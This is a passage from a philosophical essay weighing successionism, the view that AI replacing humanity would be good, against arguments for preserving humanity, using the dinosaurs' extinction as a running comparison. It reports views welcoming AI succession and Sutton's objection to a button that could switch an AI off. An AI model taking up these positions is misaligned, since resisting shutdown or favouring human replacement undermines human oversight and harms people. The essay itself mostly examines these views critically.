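Samuel Scheffler gives one reason to think these attachments are deep. In his "doomsday scenario" thought experiment, you live out your natural life knowing that everyone else will die shortly after you. Scheffler expects that many of the things you now care about would seem pointless. He concludes in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* that, in a sense, humanity's survival matters more to us than our own, because we depend on it to keep finding other things worthwhile.

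If Scheffler is right, Shiller may have underestimated how much humans would lose by being replaced. The Future Beneficence Principle applies only when the sacrifice to ourselves is comparatively small, and losing our sense of purpose might not be a small sacrifice. However, some of our projects could continue without humans. Maria might be content for successors to read her proofs and build on them, but a doctor who has spent her career on a human disease, or a parent hoping for grandchildren, would find less comfort in this. Even a heavy loss for the last few generations might be small compared with a gain of 300 billion units, so Scheffler's argument may only delay Shiller's conclusion.

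In *Rescuing conservatism*, G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when we could replace them with more valuable ones. He distinguishes two ways of valuing a thing beyond how much value it contains. We can value it as the particular thing it is, as people value an old cathedral that architects could improve on, or because of our own relation to it, as someone values a grandmother's ring. Both seem to apply to humanity. We could admit that the successors' future contains 300 billion more units of welfare and still have a reason to choose our own.

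This bias isn't absolute (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Finding Oneself in the Other*), so a large enough improvement could outweigh it. Philosophers disagree about what justifies it. In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) distinguishes three explanations, finds problems with two, and suggests that the third, object-affecting conservatism, can solve them.

Cohen's bias protects only things that already exist, and the ten billion future humans don't. If it gives us a reason to create them, that must be because humanity itself exists now and needs new members to continue. Johann Frick (2017) explores this idea in *On the survival of humanity*, where he contrasts two reasons to preserve humanity. One is to have as many happy lives as possible. The other is that humanity has *final value*, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, and that keeping it going is the appropriate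 response to that value. Successors could supply the happy lives, but their welfare alone wouldn't keep humanity in existence.

We then have to know what counts as humanity surviving. The essay *‘Humanity’* points out that Frick raises this question without settling it. It adds that people usually think of humanity as something more like a corporation, which can stay the same corporation even after all its members are replaced, than as all the humans alive. If humanity is like that, successors who grew up among us and carried on our languages, friendships and quarrels might count as its next members, just as Savulescu's silicon neighbours seemed to count as human. Successors who shared nothing with us would not count, however well their lives went.

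None of these reasons depends on humans being better than successors, so other kinds of being could use them too. Anyone able to value dinosaurs while they existed would have had a reason to keep them, even knowing that humans would come later. Once successors existed, they could appeal to Cohen's bias against a proposal to replace them with a third kind of being with a welfare of 120.

The same reasons may not require keeping humans in large numbers. Suppose one billion humans with a welfare of 50 each lived alongside nine billion successors with 80 each. The total would be 770 billion, only 30 billion less than if all ten billion were successors, and humanity would survive. Shiller could accept this, since he already allows for small human communities. Someone who thinks humanity has final value might accept it too, provided the remaining humans still carried on a civilisation and weren't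 just specimens the successors kept for variety.

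## How far does the replacement of species resemble replacement by AI?

Some people who would welcome artificial successors compare the replacement of humans to earlier replacements in the history of life, such as mammals replacing dinosaurs. Whether the comparison supports their view depends partly on why the dinosaurs died out, which scientists were wrong about for a long time.

Around 1900 many palaeontologists believed in *orthogenesis*, the theory that groups of species grow old and die from within, as individual bodies do. Moynihan says they took gigantic size and elaborate horns as signs of old age. Charles Darwin and his followers thought instead that species usually die out because better-adapted ones push them aside. On both theories, the dinosaurs died out because something was wrong with them.

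Opinion changed after Luis and Walter Alvarez studied a layer of rock from the time the dinosaurs died out. It was rich in iridium, a metal that is scarce on Earth but abundant in asteroids. Most scientists now think that a giant asteroid hit what is now Mexico and caused the extinction, although huge volcanic eruptions in India may have contributed. Even dinosaurs that were very well adapted to their environment could starve in the aftermath.

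In Scientific American's *Dismiss dinosaurs as failures...and pave a path to a bleak future*, the palaeontologist Scott Sampson adds that the impact killed only the dinosaurs alive at the time. Many other kinds had evolved and gone extinct over the previous 160 million years. Some birds survived, and because birds descend from dinosaurs, the dinosaurs never completely died out. Today there are more bird species than mammal species.

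Mammals had lived beside dinosaurs for well over 100 million years, and most were small. The impact killed many mammals too. The survivors spread into habitats that the impact, rather than competition from mammals, had emptied of large dinosaurs. The survivors' descendants eventually included horses, whales and humans.

### "Better adapted" is incomplete too

Biologists call an animal *fit* if it is good at surviving and leaving offspring in its environment. Suppose a large plant-eater and a small burrowing mammal live in the same forest and have the same number of young. Of every 100 young plant-eaters, 20 survive to breed, compared with 10 of every 100 young burrowers. Then an asteroid strikes, dust blocks the sun and most plants die. No young plant-eaters survive to breed, but 2 in every 100 young burrowers still do, because they can shelter underground and live on seeds and insects. The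 burrower is now fitter than the plant-eater, although neither animal has changed.

"Fitter" is therefore incomplete until we name an environment, just as Chang thinks "better" is incomplete until we name a covering value. Once we name an environment, we can compare how fit organisms are, but only in terms of survival and reproduction. Cholera bacteria are very fit in a city without clean water, and nobody thinks this makes them better than the people they kill. Similarly, if AI systems outcompeted humans in an economy that ran on computers, that would show that they were better adapted to that economy, but not that they were better than us.

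In *Full House* (1996), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould denied that evolution is progressive in the sense of tending to produce better beings over time. He imagined a drunk staggering at random along a pavement between a wall and a gutter. The drunk always ends up in the gutter because he can't go through the wall. Life likewise began with organisms about as simple as living things can be. Even if each lineage was as likely to become simpler as more complex, the most complex organisms alive would probably become more complex over time, because the first organisms had so little room to become simpler. Most organisms are still bacteria. Gould concluded that the arrival of brainy animals doesn't show that evolution tends towards them.

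In a 1997 review of Gould's book, the biologist Richard Dawkins agreed that evolution doesn't aim at humans, but complained that Gould had picked a human-centred definition of progress and then rejected it. Dawkins thinks lineages progress when they accumulate features that suit them better to their own way of life. Eyes have improved like this in many small steps, and so have predators and prey, in what he calls arms races. If tyrannosaurs evolve stronger jaws, plant-eaters with thicker armour do better, and then tyrannosaurs need still stronger jaws. Both sides become better equipped, but neither necessarily wins more often.

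Even if Dawkins is right, this kind of progress doesn't rank mammals above dinosaurs, because it is measured by how well each lineage is adapted to its own way of life. Triceratops was as much a product of such progress as the horse is. AI systems might improve in a similar way, with each generation better at its tasks than the last, but being better at a task is only one of the five meanings of "better".

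### The worthy successor

*Successionism* is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* mentions Hans Moravec and Marvin Minsky as early authors who thought this could be desirable. The title of Moravec's 1988 book, *Mind Children*, suggests that artificial minds would take over from us as children take over from their parents.

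In the abstract of a talk, *The future of AI*, the AI researcher Richard Sutton calls AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and thinks we should embrace it with courage and pride. He explains why in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, where he divides the history of the universe into four stages: dust gathered into stars, stars made planets, life arose on planets, and living things are now producing designed beings. So far, intelligent beings have been *replicators*, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. People, for example, have intelligent children without knowing what intelligence is. Sutton thinks that once we understand intelligence, we can design minds and change them much more freely, and those minds can design others.

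Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, uses the phrase "worthy successor" for an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. In September 2025 he held a symposium on the idea in New York, which the journalist Sigal Samuel describes in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further, and have joys and kinds of value we can't imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it? By this argument, a worthy successor must be conscious and able to spread experience and moral value further than humans can.

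Faggella also interviews people about what should come after us. In *If They’re Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, the cosmologist Martin Rees sees humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and a new form of intelligence. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a different answer in *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*. As the title indicates, he sees the successor as a whole civilisation that uses AI, which seems to leave room for humans.

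According to Samuel, people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the symposium. She considers successionism highly influential, though an invitation-only event can't show how many people hold the view. Some guests rejected it. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. Others were transhumanists, who want humanity to continue in some form, with much-altered bodies and brains. But a researcher from a large AI company told Samuel that he didn't mind if humans died out, because AI systems have learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them.

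### Was it good that the dinosaurs gave way?

One argument from the history of life is that it was good that the dinosaurs gave way to us, so it would be good if we gave way to something better. Everyone who finds the premise obvious is human, and humans probably wouldn't exist without the asteroid, so it is natural for us to be glad that it struck. But we can be glad to exist without approving of everything that led to our existence. If Maria's grandparents met in a refugee camp, she can be glad that they met and still think the war was a disaster.

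If value is always value to someone, as Korsgaard thinks, the extinction of the dinosaurs was worse for them and, at most, better for us. It was certainly bad for any Triceratops that starved in the dark, if a Triceratops could feel. It was better for us only if existing can be better for someone than never existing, which Broome and Bykvist deny. Samuel shares Korsgaard's view of value, and asks "But more valuable to whom?" when successionists say that a more valuable species could replace us.

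Someone who rejects tethered value could say that the world simply became better when humans replaced dinosaurs. There may be an answer to whether it did, but we have no way to find it, because we would have to know what would have happened otherwise. Dinosaurs might have gone on grazing for another 66 million years, or some of them might have become as clever as we are. In a letter of 1860 that Moynihan quotes, Darwin predicted that if every vertebrate died except the reptiles, their descendants would eventually be as highly developed as mammals and "possibly more intellectual". We would also have to take into account the billions of animals that humans keep on farms.

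Even if the dinosaurs' extinction made the world better, it wouldn't follow that ours would. We use the dinosaurs as our example because their extinction led to us, but it was only one of five mass extinctions in the past half-billion years. Sampson agrees that extinctions make room for new forms of life, although the living world can take up to 10 million years to recover. If making room were enough, we should welcome another asteroid, since Earth might have wonderful new inhabitants in 66 million years, but almost nobody would.

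A successionist can reply that an asteroid leaves the next inhabitants to chance, whereas we could choose our successors. That is fair, but the argument then depends, as Shiller's does, on what the successors would be like, and the example of the dinosaurs no longer supports it.

### Replacements that weren't children

Comparing AI to the mammals that replaced the large dinosaurs is inconsistent with comparing it to our children, because mammals didn't descend from dinosaurs. The last common ancestor of mammals and dinosaurs lived more than 300 million years ago. Birds do descend from dinosaurs, but they lived alongside their larger relatives for over 80 million years without replacing them.

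Successionists who want AI to be both our replacement and our offspring need a different example. In the interview with Patel, Sutton suggests the Neanderthals, "that give rise to Homo sapiens". But the Neanderthals were mostly our cousins. Many people carry a little of their DNA, and the rest of our ancestry comes from other early humans, who are a better example because their descendants gradually became us.

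We also inherited much more from those ancestors than artificial successors would inherit from us. A young Triceratops grew a body like its parents' and, if it felt anything, probably felt hunger and fear much as they did. Present AI systems inherit what humans have written down, and someone can learn what people say about hunger without becoming hungry. The AI company researcher may be right that something of humanity would survive in a machine that had learned from our books, but in that sense it would also survive in the books themselves.

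It is also unclear whether present AI systems are designed in Sutton's sense. He says designers will understand the minds they build, but Patel worries about giving so much power so quickly to entities we don't fully understand. Developers set up a training process and then have to study the resulting system to find out how it works, which by Sutton's definition is closer to having a child than to designing a mind.

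Humans could keep more of what they are by merging with AI, as some transhumanists hope. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander doubts that this will happen by default. He points out that we have never merged with swords, cars or laptops, and thinks merging with AI would be much harder because it would mean rewiring every part of the brain. He also thinks the merged beings would soon fall behind AI alone. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, teams of grandmasters and computers could beat computers playing alone, but now the human adds nothing.

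*Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) proposes a measure of how much of one being survives in another. It treats identity as a pattern of information, which includes memories, relationships and character. If the pieces of the pattern are independent, each counts in proportion to how much information it holds, and all the beings who carry a piece share the credit for it equally. Suppose Maria's pattern has ten equal pieces. After her death, a successor carries six of them, three that nobody else has and three that it shares with two other beings. Its *connectedness* to Maria is (3 + 3 × 1/3)/10 = 0.4.

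Hendrycks then multiplies connectedness by wellbeing. A successor with a wellbeing of 80 contributes 0.4 × 80 = 32 to what matters from Maria's point of view. In another possible future, there is no successor, but Maria has a niece with a connectedness of 0.7 and a wellbeing of 50, who contributes 0.7 × 50 = 35. Maria could therefore prefer the future with her niece, even though the successor would have the better life.

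Hendrycks developed the measure mainly for AI systems. He calls an update growth if it adds abilities to a system and keeps its memories and character, and destruction followed by replacement if it wipes them. The replacement of one species by another could also come in degrees. Birds, for example, would score higher than mammals as successors to the dinosaurs. But the measure covers only how much of us would survive, not whether it is the part worth keeping, so a successor would also score higher for inheriting our cruelty.

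### Would the successors feel anything?

Mammals can feel, and the animals they replaced after the extinction probably could too. Birds and mammals have similar enough brains and behaviour that the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, signed by a large group of scientists and philosophers in 2024, found strong scientific support for consciousness in both. Nobody has comparable evidence of consciousness in AI. Rethink Priorities' Digital Consciousness Model found that the evidence was against the language models of 2024 being conscious, though not decisively.

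It is hard to learn whether AI systems feel anything by talking to them. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, discuss a test that Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner proposed. An examiner asks a machine whether it thinks of itself as more than its physical parts, and how it understands reincarnation, leaving its body or swapping bodies with someone else. Lavazza and Vilaça say that advanced language models could easily pass unless developers limited what they learned. These models are trained on a great deal of human writing about souls, so good answers are weak evidence that they feel anything.

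Alexander writes that consciousness may be a basic feature of information processing, in which case anything clever enough to outcompete us would be at least as conscious as we are. But it may instead come with only a few kinds of information processing, which AI may not use. Replacing humans and other animals with AI might then erase consciousness from the universe, which Alexander thinks could be a total loss.

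Alexander also hopes that any successors would be separate individuals and care about art, philosophy and science. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips would still study physics, because physics would help it make more of them. But it might have no use for music, which he suspects is a by-product of how human brains happen to work. An AI ruthlessly optimised for one goal could easily lack any such by-products.

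Faggella could accept most of this, since he says a worthy successor must be conscious, and so could Rees. The practical disagreement is about what to do while nobody can tell whether an AI is conscious. Someone who wants as much happiness as possible may see every year of delay as a loss if the successors would flourish. But if we waited, we could still create them later, whereas we couldn't easily bring back humanity after replacing it. Darwin pointed out that once a species has disappeared, "the same identical form never reappears", because the chain of generations has broken.

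### Unlike the dinosaurs, we can refuse

Dinosaurs could not have prevented the impact or objected to what came after it, whereas humans can compare a proposed successor with what they value and decide not to build it.

Sutton argues to Patel that succession, to AI or to humans augmented by it, is inevitable. He says that no government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and that there is no consensus about how the world should be run. He also says that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

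Each step is open to question. Countries without a common government agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, so people can sometimes stop a technology without agreeing about how to run the world. The last step describes how humans came to dominate other animals, but intelligence didn't determine which animals survived the asteroid. Troodontids had some of the biggest brains for their size of any dinosaurs, and they died out while turtles and crocodiles survived.

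Even if succession is inevitable, that isn't a reason to welcome it, just as the certainty of death isn't a reason to die sooner. Moynihan also gives a historical reason to be careful about calling succession inevitable. Victorian writers described the destruction of Indigenous peoples as an unavoidable part of evolution, and some said that those peoples were being "improved out of existence". Later writers compared such losses to the end of the dinosaurs. Calling the outcome inevitable excused the choices that colonists and governments had made. Building AI also involves choices, which the extinction of the dinosaurs did not.

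Alexander asks whether we would resist technologically advanced aliens who planned to kill everyone and take Earth's resources, even if they were conscious individuals with hopes and dreams. He bets that even Larry Page, the Google co-founder who accused Elon Musk of being a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital minds, would side with the humans. Williams used a similar story to defend loyalty to our species, but Alexander appeals to rights to life, liberty and property. He says Native Americans weren't being racist when they didn't want English colonists to wipe them out. He also argues that wanting to kill us would show that the aliens are less superior than they think.

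This is a strong objection to replacement by force, but it doesn't apply to a replacement that people freely accept, which is the kind Alexander says he would be most willing to accept. Sutton also says that change should be voluntary, but this is hard to reconcile with his first step. If there is no consensus about how the world should be run, there is unlikely to be one about ending humanity, and some people would have the change imposed on them.

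Humans might also hand over power without dying out. An essay from Forethought argues that we should aim for a future in which AI makes most high-stakes moral decisions, provided it is the right kind of handoff. Nothing similar happened with dinosaurs, which never governed anything. Someone could support such a handoff because they think AI would look after humans better than humans do. That reason depends on humans continuing to exist, whereas a successionist is prepared to lose them.

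### Strange children

Successionists reply that parents raise children who turn out very unlike them, and good parents accept this. In an essay quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton asks whether you would want a button that could turn your child off if it did the wrong thing. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he thinks it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. He also tells Patel that we can choose whether to regard AI as our offspring or as something alien.

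If AI systems can feel, Sutton is right that their interests matter. But parents can accept a daughter's strange music and politics without accepting that she may kill them and take their house. Patel adds that we would worry about handing power to future humans if we expected them to be Nazis, even though they would be our descendants. He wants to give AI good values, as parents try to give their children, without planning its whole life. When Sutton asks whether there are values everyone can agree on, Patel doubts it, but thinks we can still teach honesty and a refusal to do harm.

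Another reply is that it makes no moral difference whether a successor comes from evolution or a factory. If being natural made something good, medicine would be suspect and we couldn't call the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs bad. Most philosophers would agree that being natural doesn't make something good. But this also weakens the successionists' appeal to the history of life, because the fact that species replace one another naturally then doesn't show that replacement is good.

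Successionists can also say that our attachment to humanity is a bias that evolution gave us. Sutton says there isn't anything "sacred about human DNA", and he warns against feeling entitled to a good future just because we were here first. These arguments may weaken the claim that humans are better than any possible successor, but they do less to weaken the narrower claim that people shouldn't have their lives or their children's future taken from them.

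People can be biased towards succession too. Someone who builds AI for a living and fears that it could end humanity may find it comforting to believe that the end would be a noble one. This bias doesn't show that successionism is false, any more than our evolutionary history shows that humans don't matter. Both sides still have to explain what makes one future better than another.

### One generation at a time

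Successionists often point out that humans have always been changing. Samuel agrees, noting that farming changed our diet, which reshaped our jaws. Our descendants a million years from now will probably be very unlike us even if nobody builds an artificial mind. Successionists ask why, if we can accept those descendants, we shouldn't also accept machines.

One answer is that how a change happens matters as well as its outcome. When humans change gradually, each generation raises the next, lives alongside it for decades and can argue with it. The younger generation decides what to keep, and people can notice if something goes wrong and turn back. A sudden replacement allows none of this. The people who choose the successors make the choice for everyone who would have come later.

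The argument has to rely on each generation getting a say, because small steps can still take us far from where we started. Suppose each generation has a connectedness of 0.9 to the one before, and these figures multiply. After 50 generations, a little over a thousand years, connectedness to the first generation is 0.9^50, or about 0.005. Hendrycks thinks connectedness tends to decay in roughly this way, because information degrades as it passes down a chain. By this measure, our distant descendants could be almost as foreign to us as machines.

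A generation could also approve of the next step for bad reasons, such as being addicted to a technology or having been talked into it by very persuasive AI systems. Approval counts for much more if people understand what they are approving and could say no.

This distinction doesn't rule out every artificial successor. Suppose that over several centuries people got to know artificial minds, found good evidence that these minds could feel, and freely chose to have fewer children. Shiller proposes roughly this, and it could satisfy everyone who asked only that the process be gradual and that each generation endorse it. They would need a further reason to object, such as Frick's view that humanity has final value. But the argument counts against deciding now, on behalf of those later generations, that humanity ought to end.

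### Successors as a last resort

Lavazza and Vilaça propose artificial successors for a different reason. They think humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should prevent our extinction. But if runaway climate change or an incurable virus made extinction unavoidable, they would want something to inherit as much of our value as possible. They suggest humanoid robots modelled on the one in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother plans to replace her dying daughter with a robot. Each robot would study a particular person and learn to reproduce their voice, knowledge, tastes and affections.

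The robots probably wouldn't be conscious in the way we are. Lavazza and Vilaça accept that much of what is valuable would then be lost, but think some would remain. The robots could behave generously even without moral feelings. They might also restart life from chemicals if it had been destroyed, or speed up the evolution of simple organisms until beings like us existed again.

Lavazza and Vilaça also ask whom to copy, since nobody could build billions of such robots. We might copy only the young, exclude criminals or leave places to those who could pay. People would disagree bitterly about this choice, which natural selection never required anyone to make. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest using a machine-learning algorithm to choose which human traits to pass on. But somebody would first have to decide which traits count as best, so people would have the same disagreement when setting up the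 algorithm.

*AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on their article, first objects that we might do better to spend the effort on preventing extinction, though it grants that some insurance against the worst case is reasonable. Its more serious objection is about the value of what would be left. If you could live for extra years in a state like sleepwalking, you could become brilliant at chess or finish a long novel, but you would never be aware of doing so, and nobody would ever consciously read the novel. The commentary suggests that few of us would want those years. It also questions whether there would be much value in a world of systems like DeepMind's game-playing AlphaZero, all achieving more and more with no conscious being to notice.

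Hedonists would say that it contained no value. People who think knowledge and achievement are good in themselves might find some value in it, but the sleepwalking example counts against them too. Lavazza and Vilaça argue more convincingly that the robots could bring back conscious life. That would be a good reason to build them, though a bank of frozen embryos with machines to raise them might have the same kind of value, and we wouldn't call those machines our successors. The commentary concludes that the proposal would be much stronger if the successors were conscious.

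Another commentator, Walter Glannon, asked whether creating such successors could produce value at all. Lavazza and Vilaça reply that it is uncertain whether the change would be a transition from one species to a categorically different one. In one sense, they think, the divide "cannot be compared to the evolution from one species to another" in natural history. In another, the robots would be machines that humans had programmed to act on the best human tendencies. They mention a study in which ChatGPT-4 behaved much like randomly chosen people in tests of trust, fairness and cooperation, but this is evidence only of behaviour, not feeling.

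They also concede that if the successors were totally different from us, human normative concepts wouldn't apply to them. We could then call them better only by a standard that applied to both them and us. The history of animals replacing one another on Earth doesn't provide one.
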